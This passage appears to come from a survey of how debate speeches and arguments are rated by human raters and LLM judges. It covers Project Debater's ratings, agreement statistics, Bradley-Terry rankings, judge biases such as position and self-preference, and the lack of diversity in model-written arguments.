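Li and colleagues provide a check from outside the original project. Their system, R-Debater, retrieves passages from 1,000 past debates and uses several cooperating agents to write the next speech in an unfinished debate. On 32 debates from Chinese-language tournaments, they compared it with a plain language model, a simple retrieval system that pastes the passages it finds into the prompt, and Agent4Debate, which also divides the work among agents.

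Twenty members of a university debating association rated the speeches from 1 to 10 on the six InspireScore dimensions, without knowing which system had written each one. They then chose the speech they preferred overall. The automatic scores below are for the versions built on GPT-4o.

| System | Subjective | Logic | Facts | Total | Preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Debater | 0.842 | 0.997 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 76.32% |
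| Agent4Debate | 0.821 | 0.913 | 0.631 | 0.783 | 15.79% |
| Simple retrieval | 0.761 | 0.939 | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0% |
| Plain model | 0.757 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.641 | 7.89% |

The percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from only 38 choices, about two per rater, split 29, 6, 3 and 0. If there were 38 independent choices, the 95% confidence interval for R-Debater's share would be about 61% to 87%. R-Debater's lead is clear, but the order of the bottom two systems depends on a difference of only three choices.

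People and InspireScore ranked the same systems first and second but reversed third and fourth, so five of the six pairs of systems were in the same order. Li and colleagues show the 1-to-10 ratings only as a chart and don't report correlations between the human and automatic scores on the six dimensions. The 0.64 correlation with expert scores that they report is for a different component, which grades how well a speech uses patterns of argument such as analogy or expert opinion.

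The disagreement over the bottom two systems comes from the fact score. Simple retrieval and the plain model were within 0.004 of each other on subjective quality and logic, but retrieval raised the fact score from 0.226 to 0.609, which put it in third place. None of the debaters preferred its speeches. They may have cared little about the added evidence or thought it was badly used. In the example that Li and colleagues print, simple retrieval had found generic material about corporate hierarchy and discipline that had no bearing on the opponent's main point, but a fact check would give such material full credit if it was true.

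## Rating whole speeches: LLM judges against fifteen human raters

InspireScore gives a speech six scores. A simpler method is to ask people one question about the whole speech, with enough raters that the average is fairly stable. IBM collected ratings this way while building Project Debater, and researchers have since used them to test LLM judges.

### One question, fifteen answers

IBM built Project Debater to argue live against expert human debaters, and its engineers needed to know whether each version was better than the last. In a public debate, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more votes wins. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) explains why this was a poor way to track progress. At the system's debut in 2019, 79% of the audience already agreed with its side, so it could win over only the other 21%, while its human opponent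 could win over 87%. Votes also depend on personal opinions, and staging many debates before large, impartial audiences is impractical.

So the researchers had people rate opening speeches instead. They chose 78 motions and collected up to nine speeches for each, from eight sources. The last column shows how many speeches from each source were used in the later test of LLM judges.

| Source | How the speech was made | Speeches |
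|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Recorded by an expert debater, then transcribed | 152 |
| Project Debater | Written by the full system | 76 |
| Speech-GPT2 | Written whole by GPT-2, a language model from 2019 | 76 |
| Arg-GPT2 | Separate GPT-2 arguments, strung together | 76 |
| Summit | Automatic summary of several documents | 76 |
| Arg-Search | Arguments from an argument search engine, strung together | 76 |
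| Arg-Human1 | Arguments written by people, strung together | 23 |
| Arg-Human2 | Arguments found by Project Debater and vetted by people, strung together | 76 |

Fifteen crowd workers who had done well on earlier tasks rated each speech. Raters read the speeches in random order without knowing the sources, imagined themselves in the audience, and rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The published comparison uses the ratings for one statement, "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic". The researchers also included control speeches designed to deserve low scores, so they could identify raters who probably weren't reading. Project Debater scored significantly higher than the other automatic sources and somewhat lower than the human experts.

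Raters can in principle give a 5 to a speech they disagree with, because the statement is about the speech rather than the motion. But a single score combines relevance, style, accuracy and strength of argument, so readers can't tell which of these caused a low score. Opening speeches contain no reply to an opponent, so the ratings don't measure rebuttal.

### Putting a model in a rater's place

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues used these ratings to test 23 LLM judges in *Debatable Intelligence* (2025). They removed the control speeches and two of the motions, which left 631 speeches on 76 motions. The speeches averaged 614 words. Each model received almost the same instructions as the human raters. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

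Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether a model could replace one rater. They calculated weighted kappa for every pair of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then recalculated it on those speeches with the model's scores in place of each person's in turn. They averaged the results over all pairs. A model whose average kappa matches the human average agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Several models reached this level, and Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, exceeded it.

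A model could agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other and still be far from the best possible score. Both raters' personal errors lower the agreement between them. Replacing one rater with a perfect judge would remove that rater's errors, so agreement would rise. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people who compared pairs of arguments barely agreed with each other (alpha of 0.118), yet an LLM judge matched their majority vote 72% of the time.

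Sternlicht and colleagues also compared each model with the average of all 15 ratings, across all 631 speeches. For this they used tau-C, a version of Kendall's tau for cases where one scorer has only a few scores to choose from:

τ_C = 2(C − D) / (n² × (m − 1)/m)

As before, C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and n is the number of speeches. The new term, m, is the number of different scores the judge uses, which is at most five here. With so few scores for 631 speeches, many speeches must tie, and the denominator adjusts for those ties.

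On this measure, agreement generally rose with the size of the model and jumped at about 7 billion parameters. The Qwen models show the same jump in the correlation between their average score for each source and the human average. It was 0.13 at best for the three models with up to 3 billion parameters, 0.70 for the 7-billion model, and between 0.86 and 0.91 for the three larger ones. Size and general ability didn't guarantee close agreement, since o3 did worse than several weaker models. Asking for a sentence or two of justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly and made some of the small ones worse.

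### Why kappa and tau-C rank the judges differently

Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau-C. Sternlicht and colleagues found that models whose scores were spread across the scale much as people's were tended to do well on kappa, even if they put the speeches in a worse order. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person and two judges score six speeches, A to F:

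| Scorer | A | B | C | D | E | F | Weighted kappa | Tau-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | | |
| Strict judge | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Erratic judge | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The strict judge ranks the speeches in exactly the same order as the person but scores every one too low. The erratic judge uses each score as often as the person does but gives several to the wrong speech. Kappa (here with squared weights) is higher for the erratic judge, while tau-C is higher for the strict one.

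Sternlicht and colleagues attribute the difference to kappa's correction for chance. In this example, though, the strict judge gets the lower kappa because its scores are too low, and the correction actually helps it. Its average squared gap from the person's scores is 3, against 0.67 for the erratic judge. The correction shrinks that difference because chance alone would also put a strict judge's scores far from the person's.

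Tau-C also depends on how a judge spreads its scores. A judge that gave 5 to the best tenth of the speeches and 4 to all the others would never rank a worse speech above a better one, but its tau-C would be only 0.36 because most pairs would be tied. A low tau-C can therefore come from coarse scoring as well as bad judgement. Small differences in kappa deserve little weight, because many pairs of raters scored few of the same speeches.

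### Harsh scoring

Most of the stronger judges were strict in this sense, but not equally strict with every speech. Qwen-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, much as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. It therefore rated the two sources 2.5 points apart, compared with roughly half a point for people. It differed less from people on speeches assembled from human-written arguments than on GPT-2's.

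Correcting this would mean compressing the judge's whole scale, and we would need human ratings to know by how much. Adding a constant to the scores wouldn't work, because two extra points would bring the GPT-2 speeches to about the right level but raise the human experts to 6 on a five-point scale.

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges are more decisive, and that averaging 15 people smooths out extreme ratings. Averaging can't explain the gap for GPT-2, because a source's mean score is the same whether or not the ratings are first averaged speech by speech. It can only hide that some individual raters gave scores as low as the judge model's.

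The human raters may also have been generous. Project Debater's speech for compulsory community service cites a plea to protect funding for air service to towns in Minnesota, apparently because the system matched the word "service". It also argues that community service is an important part of being on the football team. The raters gave this speech an average of 3.87. A score of 2 from an LLM judge would be lower than theirs, but defensible under any rubric that requires relevant premises. Whether that score is too harsh depends on whether it is meant to predict an audience's opinion or apply a standard.

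Newer models still give lower scores than human raters, at least on other kinds of text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on essays, dialogues and answers to questions. All three gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of the seven sets of texts with graded scales. On essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human scores were 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of any LLM judge's scores. Rounding exaggerates this gap somewhat, because nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two scores and the researchers rounded them up. More reasoning and more expensive models didn't remove the pattern.

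Not every model scores this low, however. Perplexity's Decider, a model trained to choose among fixed answers, gave the same score as the human average on 51.0% of the essay ratings, compared with 51.4% for individual human raters and 29.8% for Gemini, the best of the three LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible causes of the LLM judges' harshness, including a reluctance to award top marks and scoring conventions that the human raters knew but the written rubric left out, but they can't tell from their data which are responsible.

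### Did GPT-4.1 beat the human experts?

None of the 2021 speeches were written by a modern language model, so Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new ones of about 600 words, two for each motion. They scored these with the judge that had the highest tau-C in each of five model families: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B. All five rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher on average than the human experts' speeches. A preference for text like their own might have influenced the two OpenAI judges, but it can't explain the ratings from Claude, Llama and Qwen.

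This result shows that a general bias against machine-written text doesn't explain the judges' low scores for older machine-written speeches. It doesn't show that people would prefer GPT-4.1's speeches, because no person rated them.

The judges' agreement with people on the older speeches is weak evidence that their scores for GPT-4.1 are right. In that older collection, the human speeches were mostly coherent and many of the machine-written ones were not, so a judge that looked only at coherence would have agreed with people about which sources were better. GPT-4.1 writes coherently whether or not its arguments are good. Its speeches had neat paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking. When Sternlicht and colleagues sorted the reasons that the Llama judge wrote before its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches ranked as the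 clearest and most coherent. The researchers acknowledge that a bias towards style may have raised the scores.

In their abstract, they say only that models "may perform at a human level", but in the body of the paper they refer to models' ability to argue "more effectively than human experts". That stronger claim would need evidence about the effect on an audience. The weaker claim is plausible, since crowd workers in the study by Robinson and colleagues preferred language models to people, although those people were students, who are easier to outperform than expert debaters.

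The five judges' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, the LLM judges agreed more with each other than with the human scores on all seven graded sets. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports a similar pattern for debates in which a model looks up evidence as it argues. Frontier LLM judges often agreed strongly with one another, partly because some belonged to the same model family, but their consensus didn't reliably match the official results. The mismatch was largest on the "quality" maxim, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say only what they believe to be true and have evidence for.

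*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of what a human check might find. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments written by language models and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the LLM judges had. But the LLM judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate put it last. The graduates chose the same argument in only 100 of the 180 pairs, while chance would have produced about 90 matches. Settling the question with human ratings of GPT-4.1's speeches would therefore take many raters.

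### What an average of fifteen ratings hides

The dataset released with *Debatable Intelligence* lists every individual rating. The table shows how the 15 raters scored three of Project Debater's speeches.

| Motion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community service should be mandatory | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3.87 |
| The blockade of the Gaza Strip should be ended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 3.87 |
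| Organ donation should be mandatory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 4.40 |

The speeches on community service and Gaza have the same average, so they count as equally good under tau-C. But two thirds of the raters gave the Gaza speech a 4, while the community service speech received twice as many 5s and a 1. Debaters might therefore prefer one over the other, depending on whether they need a reliable speech or hope to delight part of the audience.

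The averages are also not precise to two decimal places. With 15 raters who differ this much, the 95% confidence interval for the community service speech's average is about 0.6 points either way. The organ donation speech averaged 0.53 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ranking these two speeches in the opposite order therefore lowers an LLM judge's tau-C score, even though the judge may not be wrong.

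Much of the organ donation speech cites polls in which people approve of organ donation, which is no reason to make it compulsory. The one rater who gave the speech a 1 may have been the only one to object to this, or may have disliked the motion or clicked the wrong number. That rater is probably not harsh in general, because the same person gave a speech for banning casinos a 5 and one for banning surrogacy a 3. Likewise, the rater who gave the community service speech a 1 gave 4s to the speeches on organ donation and surrogacy.

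### Noise, or different audiences?

Averaging is the right treatment if the 1 was a mistake, but if it was a considered objection, averaging discards the opinion of a listener whom the speech did not persuade. Researchers disagree about which assumption is better in general.

The case for averaging is strongest when the aim is to compare debaters rather than speeches. Slonim and colleagues wanted to know whether Project Debater beat its rivals over dozens of motions, and individual quirks largely cancel out over that many. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found the same with general model answers. When two experts agreed on the better of two answers and two crowd workers also agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, but their choices ranked the six models identically. Jha warns against relying on this with more models, and estimates an 86% chance that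 switching groups would change at least one model's position in a ranking of ten.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* argues that researchers should preserve disagreement between raters by publishing individual ratings and recording who gave them, since several assessments of an argument can be valid at once. Only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets it reviews include individual ratings. It also criticizes dropping raters because they disagree with their peers. Screening raters with control speeches is easier to defend, because failing an obvious one suggests inattention more than unusual taste.

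Its best evidence comes from Wachsmuth and colleagues' 304 debate-forum arguments, which students later scored on the same three-point scale that experts and crowd workers had used. On a typical argument, the experts' average score for overall quality differed from the students' by 0.69 points and from the crowd's by 0.43. Students agreed with each other more than crowd workers did (alphas of 0.233 and 0.140), so noise alone would probably have put the crowd's averages further from the experts' than the students' were. The students seem to have applied different standards from the experts. Even a judge that reproduced the experts' averages perfectly would predict the students' opinions poorly.

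Robinson and colleagues interpret the low agreement among their crowd workers as a sign that persuasiveness is subjective rather than as noise, but raters who clicked at random would also produce a low alpha. The crowd's rankings barely differed by political leaning, which is evidence against politics as the source of the disagreement. A more direct test would be to have the same people rate the same speeches again some weeks later. Disagreements that came from considered judgments would mostly recur, unlike those that came from careless mistakes.

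Another approach is to train a model to predict each rater's scores separately. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested such models on a large collection of datasets and found that they generally did better on raters who tended to agree with others. Careless raters and thoughtful dissenters are both hard to predict, so this result doesn't show which of the two a poorly predicted rater is. The models also generally did worse on the raters whose opinions are already hidden when scores are averaged.

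An LLM judge's measured agreement with humans depends on who the human raters are. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more with crowd workers than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could therefore report higher agreement for the same judge by using crowd workers instead of experts.

If the disagreement is information, an LLM judge should reproduce the spread of human opinion as well as its average. A single score can't do this, but a panel of different models might. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested the idea with 32 models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, for which many people had given answers. They measured the squared gap E between the panel's share of votes for each answer and the human share h, averaged over all questions. A random sample of k people would have an expected gap of J/k,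 where J is the average of 1 − Σh². The panel is therefore worth

J / E people

The 32 models together were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 human raters, depending on the dataset. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, since the researchers estimate a limit of 2.4 to 4.0 raters.

The same calculation can be applied to the organ donation speech. Nine of its 15 raters gave it a 5, five gave it a 4 and one gave it a 1, so J is 0.524. If every model on a panel gave it a 5, the panel would match the most common score but would not reflect the six lower ratings. E would be 0.276, and the panel would be equivalent to 1.9 people, however many models it had.

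## Comparing two arguments at a time

Many of the LLM judges that Sternlicht and colleagues tested scored speeches more harshly than people did. Harshness matters much less if the judge only has to say which of two texts is better, and many studies now collect judgements this way.

### Why a comparison can be easier than a score

Raters who compare two arguments don't need to agree on what a score of 3 means. A strict rater and a generous rater can give different scores to each argument and still agree on which argument is better.

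However, comparing each of 631 speeches with every other takes 198,765 judgements, while scoring them takes only 631. Comparisons can also make LLM judges easier to distract. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges on pairs in which one response had an added feature meant to distract them. The judges changed their preference much more often when they compared the responses directly than when they scored each one separately. When two responses were equally good by design, the judges still tended to pick a winner in direct comparisons, but often gave both the same score when scoring them separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that both people and models focus more on length and tone when they compare texts than when they score them.

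### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns the results of many comparisons into a single strength for each argument. If a_i and a_j are the strengths of arguments i and j, then

P(i beats j) = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_i) + exp(a_j))

Suppose 30 people compare each pair of three arguments for the car ban. The exhaust argument beats one about traffic noise 20 to 10, noise beats one about parking space 20 to 10, and exhaust beats parking 24 to 6. Only the gaps between strengths affect the formula, so we can set parking to 0. The strengths that make these results most probable are then 0.69 for noise and 1.39 for exhaust. Since exp(0) = 1, exp(0.69) ≈ 2 and exp(1.39) ≈ 4, the model gives:

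| Comparison | Calculation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust against noise | 4 / (4 + 2) | 67% |
| Noise against parking | 2 / (2 + 1) | 67% |
| Exhaust against parking | 4 / (4 + 1) | 80% |

If nobody had compared exhaust with parking, the model would still have predicted 80% from the other two results, so researchers can skip many pairs. This fails if preferences are circular. If exhaust beat noise, noise beat parking and parking beat exhaust, each by 20 to 10, the model would give all three the same strength and predict 50% for every pair.

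The formula doesn't account for ties, and researchers handle them differently. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* counts it as two comparisons, with each side winning one, which gives ties twice the weight. If exhaust had 20 wins, 4 losses and 6 ties against noise, its estimated chance of winning would be 77% by the first method and 72% by the second.

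### Reproducing a human ranking

The same study tested whether LLM judges could reproduce a ranking built from human comparisons. The Webis-ArgQuality-20 dataset contains 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. For 13,952 pairs of arguments, a crowd worker had chosen the better one or called a tie, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Twelve open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters each judged the same pairs three times. The researchers took the majority answer for each pair and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to these answers.

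Llama-70B did best when its prompt included three example comparisons from the same topic. Averaged over the dimensions, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.327 by Kendall's tau, 0.473 by Pearson and 0.477 by Spearman. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.493 for the model's answers on individual pairs.

That kappa is misleading because the paper's calculation gives 0.286 for random guessing and about 0.43 for always answering "A", while the standard formula would give about 0 for both. Raw agreement is easier to interpret. Llama-70B matched the crowd worker's answer on 52.9% of pairs, only six percentage points more than always answering "A" would. Crowd workers chose A on about 47% of pairs, B on about 40% and a tie on the rest. If Llama-70B used each answer as often as they did, chance agreement would be about 40% and standard kappa about 0.22.

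The ranking is better evidence that the model recognizes something about quality. Each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons, so errors on single pairs partly cancel, and always answering "A" produced a Spearman correlation of only 0.121, compared with the model's 0.477. It's hard to say how far 0.477 falls short of the best possible result, because only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed.

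Larger models usually did better within a family, but not always. These are the Spearman correlations without examples in the prompt:

| Family | Smallest model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.26 (8B) | 0.44 (70B) |
| Qwen | 0.33 (7B) | 0.47 (72B) |
| Olmo | −0.03 (7B) | 0.38 (32B) |
| Command-R | 0.36 (7B) | 0.36 (104B) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (7B) | 0.17 (8×7B), −0.09 (22B), 0.23 (8×22B) |

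Olmo-7B and Mistral-22B mostly answered "B", whichever arguments they saw. Their answers matched people's on about 40% of pairs but gave the Bradley-Terry model almost no information for ranking the arguments. Example comparisons helped Llama-70B but made most of the small and medium models worse.

No dimension was clearly harder than the others. Llama-70B's Spearman correlations were 0.479 for logical quality, 0.488 for rhetorical and 0.464 for dialectical. But the prompts didn't tell the models to ignore the other dimensions, so a model could have answered all three questions from the same general impression. This could hide differences in difficulty. Rhetoric, for example, might be harder to judge because it depends more on the audience.

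These are fairly old models, but newer ones might not do much better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on comparisons of chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, where people had picked the answer they preferred, kappa ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, and the same Llama-70B came fifth with 0.465. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, Llama-70B scored 0.283 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875. The newer models were far better at recognizing correct answers but only slightly better at predicting people's preferences. Judging argument quality may be more like predicting preferences than recognizing correct answers.

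### Order of presentation

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on which option comes first in its prompt. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) showed this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on written debates from the website debate.org, whose users had voted on the winner. The main test used 1,300 debates, chosen so that each side won half the time. The prompt contained the whole debate, then asked the judge to answer with one of two labels, such as A or B. When the researchers always listed the side against the motion second, instead of shuffling the order, GPT-4 changed 54 verdicts in that side's favour and 6 the other way.

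The labels had a larger effect. When the side against the motion was labelled "−1" and the side for it "1", instead of the reverse, GPT-4 switched 166 verdicts to the side against the motion and 11 to the side for it. GPT-3.5 switched 556 and 33.

Newer judges vary widely in how much an answer's position affects their choice. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far their rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the question doesn't expose this bias, because a judge that always prefers the same position will give the same answer each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

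The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order of the two summaries for 329 pairs, and the model chose whichever summary came second in 273 of them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A correction estimated on summaries could therefore make verdicts on debate speeches worse.

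The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and either average the verdicts or call a tie when they conflict. This removes the systematic advantage of one position, but a strongly biased judge still provides little information. Suppose a judge's preference for the second text adds β to that text's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula, and that without this bias the exhaust argument would beat the noise argument 67% of the time. With β = 1, the exhaust argument wins 42% of the time when it comes first and 84% when it comes second, for an average of 63%. With β = 3, it wins 9% and 98% of the time, for an average of 53%. The better argument still wins more often, but showing this would take many more comparisons.

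*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the texts are similar in quality. Shuffling leaves other biases in place. After Liu and colleagues randomized both the labels and their order, GPT-3.5 still favored the side supporting the motion and GPT-4 the side opposing it.

### The last word in a debate

Judges can also favour whoever speaks last. In the balanced debates that Liu and colleagues used, the winner spoke last exactly half the time. When the sides were labelled A and B, GPT-4 picked the side supporting the motion in 55% of debates when that side spoke last and in 45% when it didn't. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 61% and 33%. In the four-team debates that Liang and colleagues used, GPT-4 picked the last of the four teams to speak in 56 of its 66 verdicts.

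People may also favor the last speaker. In the original debate.org data, the last speaker won the vote 67.5% of the time. Some of this advantage can be real, since nobody can answer the last speaker's final points. A judge that rewards an unanswered rebuttal may be assessing the debate correctly, but the result is still an unfair measure of the debaters' skill.

When debaters take turns, swapping their speeches can't correct for order effects, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the models took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker. The researchers also ran simultaneous debates, in which both models write each round's speech without seeing the other's. This format gives neither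 side an extra reply and lets the researchers swap the speeches within each round, but rebuttals come a round late and both final speeches go unanswered.

### Length and self-preference

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that early debate judges favoured longer arguments even when these were of lower quality and less persuasive. This bias may have weakened. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But they tested chatbot answers with a single prompt, so the result may not carry over to debates. Some researchers limit length, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which allows 150 words per argument.

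Length can also make judgements less accurate without favouring either side. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates and compared their rankings with a formal calculation of argument strength. With a plain prompt, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the third quarter and 0.24 for the longest.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that prefers its own answer may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes the stricter test of whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than an equally wrong answer from a model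 of similar ability.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that hiding the writers' names made little difference to self-preference. Judges favoured themselves slightly less when they knew who had written what. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where models made selections instead of writing text, self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

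The two results are compatible if judges respond to a familiar style, because that style remains when a name is hidden but is absent from a bare selection. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites supporting evidence that judges favour text they find easy to predict.

A judge's preference for its own model family doesn't always change the overall winner. In *AgentLens* (2026), judges from two model families compared two coding agents, one from each family. In 18% of comparisons each judge preferred its own family's agent, and in 5% each preferred the other family's. Both judges still preferred the same agent on average.

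### Tournaments between models

Comparisons can also rank the debaters. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had nine models debate each other on 25 topics, with GPT-4 as judge. Each pair debated every topic twice, swapping roles, and a model won the topic only if it won both debates. The final ranking put 33 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

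To check GPT-4's verdicts, three student volunteers each judged the 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b. They agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 debates, or 81.3% overall. This is weaker support for the ranking than it seems, because the students could have agreed with GPT-4 about which side was easier to defend without agreeing about which model debated better. On 18 of the 25 topics, neither model won both debates, so the verdict may have depended more on the side or the speaking order than on the model. The paper also doesn't report how often the students agreed with each other.

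Moniri and colleagues argue that the judge can't bias the tournament because the roles are symmetrical. Swapping roles balances side and speaking order, but it doesn't remove a judge's preference for a certain style or for its own text. GPT-4 was both judge and contestant, and it finished first. Self-preference probably doesn't explain that result, since GPT-4 also beat Llama-2-13b by 21 topics to 0 when Llama-3-70b was the judge.

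Matches between copies of the same model show how much luck affects the results. When GPT-3.5 debated itself, one copy won both debates on three topics, and the other won both on two. Llama-2-70b's 2–1 win over Mixtral is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better.

Later tournaments often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry but on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. It updates the ratings after each match, so the order of matches affects the result. Bradley-Terry avoids this by fitting all the results together, but its scores can change when a new contestant joins. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), adding one model to a tournament of eleven sometimes shifted the others' Bradley-Terry scores substantially, while scores from TrueSkill, another rating system, barely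 changed.

### What a comparison of two texts misses

A judge that sees two texts can't tell whether a hundred others make the same argument. Suppose five models each write an essay for the car ban, and all five base their case on exhaust fumes. Each essay might beat a person's essay about parking. A Bradley-Terry ranking would then put the five at the top, and someone who read only those would see only one argument.

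In their study of New York Times debates, Kim and colleagues gave the same questions to models from five developers and took one representative main argument from each. Only 3.4% of these arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers' arguments. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued this, while others wrote about religious purification or the futility of control in suburban life.

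Larger groups contain more chances for a match, so the researchers compared groups at the same sample size. For a group of N arguments in which argument i overlaps substantially with dᵢ others, the expected share that are unique in a random sample of m is

U_m = (1/N) × Σ C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If four of five essays use the exhaust argument and one uses parking, U₅ is 0.2, because only the parking essay is unique. In a sample of two, an exhaust essay is unique only if the other essay is about parking, which has a chance of 1/4, so U₂ = (4 × 0.25 + 1)/5 = 0.4.

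Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised the unique share to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But each model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments people had made, and much of the new variety came from arguments that no human writer had used.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether six automatic evaluators favour common arguments. Three were reward models, which learn from people's choices to predict which text people would prefer. The other three were LLM judges, of which two used general-purpose procedures (MT-Bench and WildBench) and one used the 15 argument-quality scores of Wachsmuth and colleagues. The first two columns of figures give the share of debates in which the evaluator preferred essays with a common argument to those with a unique one. The last column covers pairs in which a person and a model made the same main argument.

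| Evaluator | Common argument preferred, human essays | Common argument preferred, varied model essays | Model's essay preferred, same argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% | 100.0% |
| MT-Bench judge | 64.3% | 69.4% | 89.3% |
| WildBench judge | 70.3% | 64.0% | 89.5% |
| Argument-quality judge | 62.0% | 63.7% | 96.2% |
| Creative-writing reward model | 59.3% | 61.8% | 50.7% |

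All six models favoured common arguments, although the creative-writing model's 59.3% could be due to chance. In the last column, that model showed no preference (50.7%), while the other five strongly favoured essays written by models.

A preference for common arguments isn't necessarily a mistake, because an argument may be common because it is good. Kim and colleagues measured diversity rather than quality, so their results don't show whether the common arguments were better. In the last column, both essays in each pair made the same main argument, so its quality can't explain the result. The models may have supported it better, or the evaluators may have liked their style. Wording alone probably doesn't explain the preference. When the researchers compared only the main arguments and paraphrased the human versions, the MT-Bench judge still preferred the models' versions in 78% of debates,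 down from 87%, and ArmoRM's preference rose from 78% to 85%.

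## Oxford-style debates between a language model and experienced debaters

In a debate, unlike in an essay or an opening speech, a model has to answer someone who is challenging its arguments. Its opponents in the study by Robinson and colleagues were students. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used stronger opponents. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each.

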